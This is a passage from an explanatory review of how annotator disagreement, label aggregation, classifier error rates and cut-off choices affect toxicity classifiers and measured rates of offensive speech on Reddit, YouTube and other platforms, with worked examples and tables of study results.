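Suppose the program predicts an average rating of 0.6 from one group and 1.6 from another. A jury with six seats for each group has an average of 1.1, so the comment is labeled toxic. Moving one seat to the first group lowers the average to 1.02, which is still toxic, and moving two lowers it to 0.93, which isn't. The program can search for the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict, so a user can see how much the result depends on who is on the jury. The jury's makeup can also vary by topic, for instance with more women for comments about women.

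The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives one prediction per comment. A version given only the annotators' groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals, consistent with the demographic findings in the previous section. The error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65.

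An error of 0.61 is still large when the cut-off for toxicity is 1. Averaging reduces the error. For 550 comments that ten people had rated, jury learning's predicted average was off by 0.27, against 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. That comparison favours jury learning, because its model was given the identities of the ten raters.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed the juries from 16 of them. Non-White people's share of these juries was 2.9 times their share of the dataset's annotators, and non-binary people's share was 31.5 times as large. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. Two random annotators disagreed about the reversed comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments. Some of the reversals may be due to the different model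 rather than the choice of jurors, since the study didn't include a jury with the same make-up as the dataset.

The researchers acknowledge that nothing in the method stops someone from picking a jury of racists. They recommend that platforms publish the composition of their juries. They also warn that a company could use a jury to avoid blame for its own policy, and that storing jurors' race, politics or sexual orientation puts the annotators' privacy at risk.

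### Comparing posts instead of classifying them

Another option is to change the question. If annotators disagree because their thresholds differ, asking them only to compare posts avoids the problem.

Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021), in *Ruddit*, used this approach for 6,000 Reddit comments. They showed crowd workers four comments at a time and asked which was the most offensive and which the least. Those two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Each comment appeared in eight different sets of four, and six people judged each set, which makes 48 judgments per comment. The comment's score is:

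score = share of judgments that chose it as most offensive − share that chose it as least offensive

A comment judged 48 times, and chosen as most offensive 30 times and least offensive 6 times, scores 30/48 − 6/48, or 0.5. The scale runs from −1 for the most supportive comments to 1 for the most offensive.

To test reliability, the researchers repeatedly split the answers to each question into two halves and calculated scores from each half. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.88. This figure describes averages over many judgments, which are steadier than individual answers, so it isn't comparable to a kappa. It fits the pattern Ross and colleagues found in German tweets, where individuals agreed poorly but groups largely agreed on which tweets were worse.

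Models can learn these scores fairly well. Predictions from HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on comments from banned Reddit communities, correlated with them at 0.886. The correlation fell to 0.808 on a version of the dataset without comments containing swear words, and to 0.781 on a version limited to comments with scores between −0.5 and 0.5.

A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of readers, or any other share, would take offence, because nobody answered that question. A comment's score also depends on the other comments in the collection. The method needs more answers too, with 95,255 for 6,000 comments, or about 16 each, compared with CrowdFlower's default of three. Like CrowdFlower's trust scores, its quality check reflects the requester's judgment, because Hada and colleagues discarded all the answers of anyone who got less than 70% right on questions that the researchers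 had answered themselves.

### Three ways of training on HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues compared majority labels, soft labels and per-annotator outputs by training BERT with each on HateXplain, whose posts are labelled hateful, offensive or normal. The per-annotator version had 106 outputs, one for each annotator who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and classified each post by averaging their probabilities.

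The test set has 950 contested posts. On 405 of them (the 42.6% mentioned earlier), annotators split only between hateful and offensive. The table shows the share of posts on which each model matched the majority label, except in the last row.

| Test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Unanimous | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
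| Contested | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Split only between hateful and offensive | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Contested, majority label "hateful" | 0.743 | 0.730 | 0.760 |
| Contested, majority label "offensive" | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| Average confidence when wrong on a hateful/offensive split | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

(The paper gives the size of the test set as 1,892, but its totals for the three classes add up to 1,924, which also fits the overall accuracies better.)

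Soft labels made almost no difference to accuracy, and the small differences on contested posts were not statistically significant. Per-annotator outputs did slightly better on unanimous posts and worse on contested ones, mainly because the model rarely predicted "offensive" for contested posts with that label. Too little data per annotator could explain this. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, the Gab annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, and annotators with fewer than 1,000 answers seemed to cause problems in the emotion tasks. On HateXplain, annotators needed only 50 labelled posts to get their own output, and each output had to learn three classes instead of two.

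Low confidence on errors is useful because moderators can check low-confidence posts but can't pick out confident mistakes. Confidence on misclassified posts fell from 0.710 to 0.495, but averaging 106 outputs that disagree will lower confidence on almost every post. To know whether low confidence became a better sign of error, we would also need the confidence on correctly classified posts, which the paper doesn't report.

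The researchers also looked for the cause of the splits between "hateful" and "offensive" by comparing the words that annotators had highlighted to justify their labels. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. If one person highlights four words and another highlights three of those plus a new one, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

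Pairs of annotators who chose different labels had an average overlap of 0.586 in the words they highlighted, about the same as the 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label. In 58.2% of the pairs with different labels, the overlap was above 0.5, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators seem to have noticed the same things and disagreed about how bad they were, which supports the threshold explanation of disagreement. The overlap is weaker evidence against carelessness, because someone who barely read a short post with one obvious slur would probably highlight the slur too.

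A statistical test by Muhumuza and colleagues supports the claim that annotators disagreed more often about offensive posts (67.9%) than about hateful (50.5%) or normal ones (35.5%). The researchers describe disagreement as concentrated at the boundary between hateful and offensive, but the test doesn't show this, and at least one annotator chose "normal" in 57.4% of the contested posts.

### The label used for scoring

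The researchers conclude that changes to training can't fix the problem and that dataset makers should collect labels differently, for instance on a graded scale of harm. But every accuracy in the table measures how often a model matches the majority label. The alternatives to majority vote are meant for contested posts, which that label may summarise poorly, so scoring against it can't show whether they do better. Accuracy also depends only on a model's top choice. A soft-label model that predicted every two-to-one split exactly would get the same accuracy as a model that was 99% certain of the majority label every time.

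Even a classifier that always gave the answer most people would choose would score badly on contested posts under this test. Suppose 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. Three annotators would split two to one for "hateful" 43.2% of the time and two to one for "offensive" 28.8% of the time. "Hateful" would therefore be the majority label in 60% of two-to-one splits, and the classifier would score 0.60. If 80% of people would choose "hateful", it would score 0.80. Nobody knows how evenly opinion divides on the contested posts in HateXplain, but a score of 0.58 on them may be closer to the best achievable score than it appears.

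Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed scoring classifiers against individual annotators instead. The difficulty is that some individual answers are slips, and it would be unfair to count those against the classifier. Their method estimates how common slips are from people who labelled the same item twice. If someone departs from their usual answer with probability *f*, two of their answers will differ with probability *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives:

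*f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

For one group of contested comments in a large Jigsaw dataset, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *f* is about 0.18. The next step removes the slips from the vote. With two options, if a share *p* of answers were "toxic", the corrected share is:

corrected share = (*p* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

If six out of ten answers are "toxic", the corrected toxic share is about 65%. The paper's worked example has 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% unassigned, which doesn't follow from this formula. The researchers then draw ten labels for each comment from the corrected shares and score the classifier against all of them.

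A hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label has perfect precision and recall when scored against majority labels. When it is scored against individual people's answers in the Jigsaw data, its precision falls to 0.774 and its recall to 0.494. Recall falls this far because many "toxic" answers come from people who were outvoted. If 40% of people find a comment toxic, the classifier labels it non-toxic and misses all of their answers.

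A real classifier's ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The imaginary classifier still agreed with individuals 99.7% of the time on a task with clearer answers, choosing the right meaning of a word.

The correction is imperfect. In 2,662 cases, someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, so Gordon and colleagues could treat that person's most common answer as their real opinion. The correction moved the accuracy estimate only 27.4% of the way towards the one based on those opinions. It also assumes that the annotators resemble the people the classifier's decisions will affect.

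### Measuring predicted shares

The natural test for a classifier that predicts shares is how far its predictions are from the real ones. The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences over all the options. For a post with shares of 2/3 and 1/3, a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.47 away, and a prediction of 1 and 0 is 0.67 away. For rating scales, the Wasserstein distance also counts how far along the scale the predicted answers would have to move to match the real distribution. Moving a quarter of them by two points gives a distance of 0.5, twice as much as moving them by one.

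The organisers of the Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, a series of open competitions, score entries this way. The 2023 edition covered misogyny, hate speech and offensive language, and used cross-entropy alongside F1. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, which replaced cross-entropy with the two distances because earlier work had found that cross-entropy could behave counterintuitively. The fifteen teams that entered had to predict the shares of answers, particular annotators' answers, or both, on four datasets about sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. None of the datasets covered offensive speech, so the results are only indirectly relevant here.

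The top two systems overall used large language models. Both put a person's earlier answers into the prompt, asked the model to predict that person's next answer, and then added up the predictions to get the shares. In the winning system, the earlier answers made a big difference, while demographic details had almost no effect. The third-placed system used the much smaller BERT and beat both of the top systems on the two smallest datasets, which had 500 items and four annotators each.

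Irony is probably the closest of the four tasks to offensiveness, because it involves short social media exchanges and a yes-or-no judgment by a large crowd. On this task, the winner's predicted shares were 0.422 away from the real ones on average, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that gave every item the most common set of shares. The winner predicted 28.9% of individual answers wrongly, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline on individual answers. Newer language models might do better. The competition didn't test the harder task of predicting answers from new annotators, because every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data.

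### Majority vote on a large Twitter dataset

Shin and Schoenauer Sebag (2022), in *Can we get smarter than majority vote?*, trained classifiers on about 380,000 tweets with 1.9 million individual labels, far more data than most academic projects have. The classifiers were meant to detect "marginally abusive" content, which Twitter might stop recommending without removing. They compared majority vote with Dawid-Skene, two newer methods of estimating annotators' accuracy, and two per-annotator models based on *Dealing with Disagreements*.

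The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision across all levels of recall. Each score is an average over three training runs.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | 0.689 |
| Majority vote | 0.689 |
| Per-annotator, two versions | 0.683 and 0.683 |
| Snorkel | 0.675 |
| FlyingSquid | 0.658 |

Only the last two methods differed significantly from majority vote, and both were worse. In a separate comparison, replacing majority labels with soft labels raised the score from 0.681 to 0.683. Soft labels also helped slightly with the other three consolidation methods, so Shin and Schoenauer Sebag recommend them as a default.

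There was little left to gain with this much data, since majority vote did about as well with only 80% of the training tweets. The extra information in individual answers might matter more to a smaller project. But the test labels were again majority votes. The study is therefore good evidence that a platform can keep using majority labels if its goal is to predict the majority's verdict, but it provides little evidence about how well each method predicts the minority's objections.

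### Someone still has to decide

Training on the spread of answers moves the threshold to a later stage but doesn't remove it, because a moderator still has to decide whether to take a post down. Gordon and colleagues raised this objection to soft labels in 2021, arguing that even a model that predicted everyone's answers perfectly could face complaints, because the platform has to make one decision and many users will disagree with it. Jury learning also has a cut-off, at an average rating of 1, and anyone using Ruddit has to pick the score at which a comment becomes unacceptable.

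Moving it is still useful, because each platform can then set the threshold according to the costs of its own mistakes. Suppose it counts a cost for each reader who would object to its decision. It should then remove a post when:

share who find it offensive > cost of wrongly removing / (cost of wrongly removing + cost of wrongly leaving up)

If wrongly removing a post is three times as bad as leaving an offensive one up, the threshold for removing a post is 0.75. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5, as in a majority vote. A platform can use one classifier for several purposes by setting different thresholds, and can change them later without paying annotators to relabel the posts.

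These thresholds work only if the predicted shares are accurate. When a classifier predicts 0.2, about a fifth of readers should object. A high score against majority labels doesn't show that they would. To check this, a platform would need to collect many answers for each post in a sample of its own posts and compare the share of readers who object with the predicted share.

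## What the choices do to measurements of toxicity

The share of a forum's posts that a classifier flags depends on the method used to combine annotators' judgments into training labels, the classifier's error rate, and often a cut-off score. Nithyanand and colleagues published enough detail about their Reddit study for readers to check how much its conclusions depend on such choices.

### Offensive comments on Reddit

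Nithyanand and colleagues studied whether people are ruder when they discuss politics online, and whether the 2016 US presidential campaign made them even ruder. They started with two billion Reddit comments from January 2015 to January 2017, removed very short comments and those by deleted accounts, and took a random 10% of the rest. This left 168 million comments, about 39 million from 21 popular political subreddits (Reddit's individual forums) and 129 million from all the others.

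Their classifier, trained on the CrowdFlower tweets, labels each comment using only the word closest to the "hate vector", so the comment's other words, their order and any quotation marks have no effect. The team learned the positions of words from all two billion comments because some words have special meanings on Reddit, where "karma" means the points people earn for popular posts.

A classifier has more chances to wrongly flag a long comment than a short one. If each harmless word had a 0.1% chance of looking offensive, the classifier would wrongly flag 2% of 20-word tweets but almost 10% of 100-word comments. Tweets had a length limit and Reddit comments were often longer, so the classifier's error rate on tweets may be a poor guide to its error rate on Reddit.

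The classifier flagged 8.4% of political comments and 7.8% of other comments. The share stayed steady outside politics, but in political subreddits it rose from July 2016, around the time of the party conventions, and did not fall after the election. Readers of political subreddits were 2.6% more likely than readers elsewhere to come across a flagged comment before July, and 14.9% more likely from July onwards. Individual subreddits differed far more, from 2.4% of comments flagged on r/askscience to 15.1% on r/tifu, where people describe their own blunders.

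### The confidence cut-offs

Nithyanand and colleagues also tested whether better labels make a better classifier. They repeated the training and testing using only tweets whose confidence score was at least 0, 0.35 or 0.70. A cut-off of 0 keeps every tweet. With three equally trusted annotators, a cut-off of 0.35 removes only tweets that all three labelled differently, and 0.70 keeps only unanimous tweets. At 0.70, accuracy was 5 to 7% higher and precision up to 5% higher, and they concluded that label quality matters a great deal.

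But the Reddit paper applied each cut-off to the test tweets as well as the training tweets, so the test also became easier. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, an easier test accounted for almost all of a similar gain. The Reddit paper doesn't report results for a classifier trained on high-confidence tweets and tested on all tweets, which would show whether the easier test explains the gain here too.

The paper also does not state whether anyone recalculated the confidence scores after merging the hateful and offensive classes. If the researchers used the scores as released, the 0.70 cut-off removed tweets whose annotators disagreed only about whether they were hateful or offensive.

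### Is the flagged share a lower bound?

The classifier's precision was above 95% and its recall above 85% on the high-confidence tweets. Nithyanand and colleagues inferred that it was more likely to underestimate than overestimate offensive speech, so their Reddit figures were probably a lower bound.

The inference is correct for the test tweets. Suppose there were 1,000 of them, half offensive. A classifier with 85% recall and 95% precision would correctly flag 425 of the 500 offensive tweets and wrongly flag about 22 others. It would therefore undercount the offensive tweets, flagging about 447 in total instead of 500.

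Reddit has a very different mix of comments, since harmless comments far outnumber offensive ones on most forums. To estimate the false alarms there, we need the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flags. In this example it is 22 out of 500, or 4.4%.

The flagged share of any collection is made up of offensive posts the classifier catches and harmless posts it flags by mistake:

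flagged share = recall × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

Rearranging this gives the true prevalence:

true prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For political comments, that is (0.084 − 0.045) / (0.85 − 0.045), or about 4.9%.

| | Political comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| Estimated true prevalence | 4.9% | 4.1% |
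| Share of flagged comments that are offensive | 49% | 45% |

Out of every 1,000 political comments, about 49 would be offensive, and the classifier would catch 41 of them. It would also flag 43 of the 951 harmless ones. Its precision, which was 95% on the tweets, would fall to about half on Reddit, and the 8.4% of comments it flagged would overstate the true rate of about 4.9%.

With these error rates, false alarms outnumber misses when fewer than about 23% of posts are actually offensive. This threshold is the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the share of offensive posts missed, or 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.15). Few of the forums in the study are likely to have that high a share of offensive posts.

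This calculation is an illustration, not a corrected estimate for Reddit. It treats "above 95%" and "above 85%" as exact figures and assumes that half of the high-confidence test tweets were offensive. Unanimous tweets are often harmless, so the real share may have been lower. If it was 35%, the false positive rate would be 2.4% and the estimate for political comments would rise to 7.3%, still below the flagged share.

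The calculation also assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on Reddit comments as on tweets, which can't be true on every subreddit. In the study's own results, the classifier flagged only 2.4% of comments on r/askscience, which would be impossible if it wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless comments there. Its average false positive rate on Reddit could be lower than 4.5%, or higher if it often wrongly flagged long comments. If recall was still 85%, the false positive rate would have to be below about 1.4% for 8.4% to be a lower bound, and the published figures don't show whether it was.

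Nithyanand and colleagues call their findings an upper bound on offensiveness in online political discussion generally, because Reddit allows pseudonyms and has a strong free-speech culture. This is consistent with the earlier claim, which was about Reddit alone. But if 8.4% is too low for Reddit, and Reddit is more offensive than other sites, the true share elsewhere could be higher or lower than 8.4%.

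### Corrections in recent studies

Epidemiologists use the same formula, which they call the Rogan-Gladen correction, to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. Some researchers now apply it to toxicity. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI language model, label about 336,000 Reddit posts as toxic or not. It flagged 30.0% of posts in communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, and 4.4% in general AI communities.

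Three of the researchers also labelled a sample from each group, and readers can work out the model's errors in each group from their results.

| | Communities about the AI conflict | General AI communities |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the sample | 382 | 384 |
| Toxic according to the researchers | 105 (27.5%) | 7 (1.8%) |
| Flagged by the model | 108 (28.3%) | 12 (3.1%) |
| Flagged posts that were toxic | 83 (77%) | 5 (42%) |
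| False positive rate | 9.0% | 1.9% |

In the more toxic communities, the model's misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. In the general communities, where toxic posts were rare, it flagged almost twice as many posts as the researchers did, as the formula predicts.

The correction gives a prevalence of about 29.9% for the first group and 3.7% for the second. It also raises the odds ratio from 9.23 to 11.10. This ratio is the odds that a post in the first group is toxic divided by the same odds for the second. Using only the human labels gives an odds ratio of 20.42, but that figure depends on seven toxic posts from the general communities. All three calculations support the claim that the first group is much more toxic, but they leave the size of the gap uncertain.

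The correction works here only because it uses separate error rates for the two groups. The model wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless posts across the two samples combined. Using that rate for the general communities, where the model flagged 4.4% of all posts, would give a negative estimate of prevalence.

An estimate of the share of hate speech can be exactly right by accident. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, asked three small, older language models to label 500 tweets, 43.0% of which human labels marked as hate speech. Two of the models labeled 70.6% and 75.2% of the tweets as hateful. The third, Zephyr, labeled exactly 43.0%, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. The number of misses happened to equal the number of false flags because hate speech was so common in the sample. With the same error rates, Zephyr would flag 26% of posts in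 a forum where 5% were hateful.

Error rates are estimates too, and small mistakes in them matter most when toxicity is rare. Suppose a researcher checks 200 harmless Reddit comments and finds that the classifier wrongly flagged nine of them, or 4.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from roughly 2% to 8%. If the classifier flags 8.4% of comments and has 85% recall, the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7.7%. *AuAu* (2026), which measures authoritarian views in language model outputs, deals with this by repeatedly resampling both the outputs and the human labels used to estimate the error rates, so its intervals include both kinds of uncertainty.

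Another approach is to label a sample of the posts that the classifier flagged and a sample of those it didn't, both from the collection under study:

true prevalence = flagged share × share of flagged posts that are offensive + unflagged share × share of unflagged posts that are offensive

Checking a sample of the labels in the dataset being measured avoids borrowing error rates from another dataset. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) includes such a check of 200 conversations that a language model had labeled toxic. The conversations came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Seven were not toxic, or 3.5%, with a confidence interval from 1.42% to 7.07%. In two of the seven, a user was merely impatient about an unfixed bug.

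Checking the unflagged posts is harder because offensive ones are rare among them. In the Reddit illustration, about 0.8% of unflagged political comments would be offensive, so a researcher who labelled 500 of them would expect to find about four.

### Trends and quoted insults

A classifier that gets the overall level wrong can still be right about a trend. If recall and the false positive rate stay constant, then:

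change in flagged share = (recall − false positive rate) × change in true prevalence

As long as recall is higher than the false positive rate, the flagged share rises with the true share, but by less. With the error rates from the Reddit illustration, the flagged share moves about 0.8 points for each one-point change in the true share. The gap between political and other comments would therefore be larger than the flagged shares suggest. The flagged share was 8% higher for political comments, but the estimated true prevalence is 18% higher.

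The rise after July 2016 would also be real under this condition, and somewhat larger than measured. The steady share in other subreddits is good evidence that the way the classifier handled Reddit comments in general had not changed, but its errors on political comments could still have changed.

Nithyanand, Schaffner and Gill (2017), in *Online Political Discourse in the Trump Era*, ran the same classifier on comments from as far back as December 2005. This time they used all 130 million comments from 124 political subreddits, plus a sample of 332 million others. They concluded that political discussion from May 2016 to May 2017 was more offensive than in any other 12-month period in Reddit's history. By May 2017 the classifier was flagging about 10% of political comments, nearly 30% more than for other comments. (Reddit's history was then 12 years long, but its first political subreddit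 dates from January 2007, so the comparison covers about a decade.)

The follow-up paper acknowledges that the classifier can't distinguish offensive comments from comments that quote offensive speech. For example, it flagged comments quoting Donald Trump's derogatory remarks about Mexican immigrants in the speech announcing his candidacy. People probably quoted such remarks more often as the campaign went on, and mostly in political subreddits. If so, the false positive rate rose in the same period and the same subreddits as reported offensiveness, and this couldn't be detected from the flat trend in other subreddits.

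If the flagged share of other comments stayed at 7.8%, the flagged share of political comments would have risen from about 8.0% before July 2016 to 9.0% afterwards. If true prevalence had not changed, the classifier would have needed to flag only one more in every hundred harmless political comments to produce that rise.

Quotation is a less convincing explanation for the largest change in the follow-up. In Republican subreddits, the flagged share rose from 5.1% in June 2015, when Trump entered the race, to 12.8% in May 2016. Quotes alone would account for this rise only if the classifier had begun to flag about eight more in every hundred harmless comments. Quotes might still explain part of the rise, and part of the strong correlation (0.84) that Nithyanand and colleagues found between Trump's poll numbers in the primaries and offensiveness in those subreddits, because a more popular candidate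 is likely to be quoted more.

The researchers could have tested this by reading a few hundred flagged comments from before and after July 2016 and counting the quotations. Neither paper reports doing so. The claim about a record year may well be right, but it depends on an error rate that nobody measured over time.

### A false trend in reply threads

Newer classifiers can create false trends too. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested the common belief that online discussions become more toxic as replies pile up. They used 1.25 million news-site comments labelled by crowd workers, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators did. By this standard, the share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the same comments, the share rose by 0.93 points per level.

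The main cause of the false rise was the word "you". Haiku wrongly flagged 12% of harmless comments that did not contain "you" or a variant such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single crowd worker wrongly flagged 6% and 10%. People address each other more as a conversation continues, so these words appeared in 23% of harmless opening comments but 61% of harmless comments six or more replies down. When the researchers changed "you" to "they" throughout a sample of threads and had Haiku label them again, about two-thirds of the false rise disappeared.

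The usual correction increased a false rise of 0.93 points per reply level to 2.02. It assumes that error rates are the same at every level, so it treats the measured rise as an underestimate of a real one and enlarges it. Using separate error rates for each level would avoid this, but requires enough human labels at every level.

Older classifiers did not have this problem. Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, showed almost no change in toxicity from one reply level to the next. Yue and Vance suggest choosing comments for human labeling based on the trend being measured, for example by including many from deep in the threads. In their simulations, about a thousand well-chosen human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's result.

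### How the counting rule changes a finding

The human labels in such a comparison also depend on how many annotators must call a comment toxic. Yue and Vance tested whether toxicity is contagious by comparing replies to toxic comments with replies to harmless ones. When at least half of a comment's annotators had to call it toxic, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic. The ratio was 1.96 when the threshold was 30% and 3.72 when it was 80%. With one randomly chosen annotator per comment, it fell to 1.63, because random differences between annotators make any real association look weaker.

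All of these ratios come from the same annotators' answers. A researcher could describe toxicity as mildly or strongly contagious depending on which ratio they reported, and each ratio would be correct for its own definition. But comparing a ratio from one paper's strict rule with a ratio from another paper's lenient rule would be misleading, even if both papers called the label "toxic".

Audits of moderation have the same problem. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) examines AutoMod, the automatic filter on the streaming site Twitch. One of its test datasets records how strongly annotators agreed that each sentence was offensive, so the auditors could choose how much agreement a sentence needed to count as hateful. AutoMod's recall was lower when they required less agreement, because the sentences counted as hateful then included subtler examples. A platform could therefore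 report higher recall for the same filter by requiring more agreement.

### Nine classifiers on YouTube

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked how much a measurement would change if a researcher picked a different classifier. They reduced the labels in eight well-known datasets, including the Davidson data, HateXplain and OLID, to "offensive" and "not offensive", then trained the same language model, BERT, separately on each. They ran these eight classifiers and a ninth, Detoxify, on three million YouTube comments, a million each from the channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC.

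The classifiers agreed poorly with one another. Fleiss's kappa was 0.27 for comments on CNN's videos, 0.25 for Fox News's and 0.22 for MSNBC's. It was between 0.18 and 0.29 on nine other collections from YouTube, Twitter, Reddit and Gab.

| Number of classifiers that flagged the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| None | Nearly half |
| Exactly one | About 17.5% |
| Four or five | 10.1% |
| All nine | 0.03% |

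Roughly one comment in six was flagged as offensive by only one of the nine classifiers. Counting every comment that at least one classifier flagged would make more than half of the comments offensive, while requiring all nine to agree would reduce that to 3 in 10,000.

Label consolidation is only part of the cause. The eight datasets came from different sources, including Twitter, Facebook, Gab, Reddit and Wikipedia, and their makers gave annotators different definitions. The offensive share of the training data also ranged from 9% for the Wikipedia comments to 83% for the Davidson data, and a classifier trained mostly on offensive examples tends to flag more. The audit measures the overall effect of the choice of training data, but isolating the effect of the counting rule requires training on the same posts with labels produced by different rules. Pandya and colleagues did this for sexist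 tweets, and changing the rule alone made BERT flag noticeably more of them.

The audit also has no correct labels for the three million comments, so it can't show which classifier was closest to human opinion. Weerasooriya and colleagues therefore had about 20 people judge each of 2,310 comments. In a pilot, 66% of the crowd workers who signed up were Democrats and 23% were Republicans, so for the main study the researchers reserved at least six places per comment for each of three groups: Democrats, Republicans and Independents. They compared the groups' majority answers using Cohen's kappa.

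| Groups compared | General comments | Comments mentioning abortion | Comments mentioning guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Classifiers' majority and Democrats | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Classifiers' majority and Republicans | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

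On general comments, people from different parties agreed with each other more than with the classifiers. On comments about guns, no two groups agreed better than chance, and on abortion only Independents and Republicans did. Labels from an ordinary pool of crowd workers, most of them Democrats, could therefore lead to different measurements of toxicity in these debates than labels from a politically balanced group.

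The part of the study that found a political gap would be worth repeating before anyone relies on it. Panels of six or seven people will sometimes reach different majorities even if they all belong to the same party, and the study doesn't compare these kappas with agreement between same-party panels. The researchers also deliberately included many general comments that had divided the classifiers, which were probably harder for people too. And a kappa of zero on guns is surprisingly low, since one would expect people of any party to agree about a crude insult.

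People also find many comments offensive that they don't want removed. Democrats and Republicans each thought only 23% of the general comments they found offensive should be banned from social media, and Independents thought 17% should be. So a high measured rate of toxicity is weak evidence that people want much stricter moderation.

### Where to put the cut-off

Many toxicity classifiers give each text a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher chooses the cut-off score at which a text counts as toxic. This choice can affect the measured rate of toxicity as much as the choice of classifier does. In *AI Security Literacy* (2026), raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of prompts labelled toxic from 35.6% to 12.4%.

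Recent studies differ widely in what they examine. *ShareChat* (2025) measures toxicity in conversations with chatbots, while *BEAVER* (2025) tests how likely language models are to continue a prompt with toxic text. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) covers 110 million messages from Parler, a social network popular with US conservatives. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) compares conservative discussion on Reddit and Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network.

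| Study | Classifier | Cut-off | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ShareChat* | Detoxify | 0.1 | Second measurement with OpenAI's moderation tool |
| *BEAVER* | Detoxify | 0.5 | Repeated at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 |
| *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* | Detoxify | None, uses the score itself | Separate count of messages with hateful terms |
| *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* | Perspective API | None, uses the score itself | Repeated with scores of 0.5 or less set to zero |

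A cut-off of 0.1 is very low. One of the Parler study's examples, "Time to boycott Amazon", has a Detoxify score of just over 0.1, so it would count as toxic under ShareChat's rule, although the two studies seem to have used different versions of Detoxify and the score might differ between them. ShareChat's researchers chose 0.1 to match an earlier dataset of chatbot conversations. That makes the two datasets easier to compare, but the percentages are not a good guide to how many messages people would find toxic.

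Moving the cut-off has little effect if few texts score between the old value and the new one. In BEAVER's test of 318 prompts, raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts from 243 to 201 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 251 to 227 for Gemma 3 12B, but no model moved into a different risk category. Comparing results at two cut-offs is useful because it shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

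Using the score itself requires no cut-off, but it assumes that equal steps on the scale mean equal amounts of toxicity. Ten messages scoring 0.1 have the same total as one message scoring 1.0, although ten mild complaints are hardly equivalent to one vicious attack. Setting low scores to zero, as in the Truth Social study, tests whether the result depends on many slightly raised scores.

That study also argues that any bias in the classifier is shared across platforms, so comparisons between them remain valid. This holds only if the classifier makes the same errors on both. Even within Reddit, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini's false positive rate was nearly five times as high in one group of subreddits as in the other. Labelling a few hundred posts from each platform would show whether the assumption is reasonable.

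A cut-off can also change the apparent size of a trend. Yue and Vance measured how toxicity increases with the number of comments under a news article. Two classifiers, Detoxify and IMSYPP, flagged 3.8% and 37.3% of comments at their usual cut-offs. Each time the number of comments doubled, the toxic share rose by 0.15 percentage points according to Detoxify and 1.58 points according to IMSYPP. Most of this tenfold difference came from the cut-offs. When Yue and Vance adjusted them so that each classifier flagged as many comments as the crowd workers had, the increases were 0.32 and 0.34 points, compared with 0.32 in the crowd's labels.

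### The end of Perspective API

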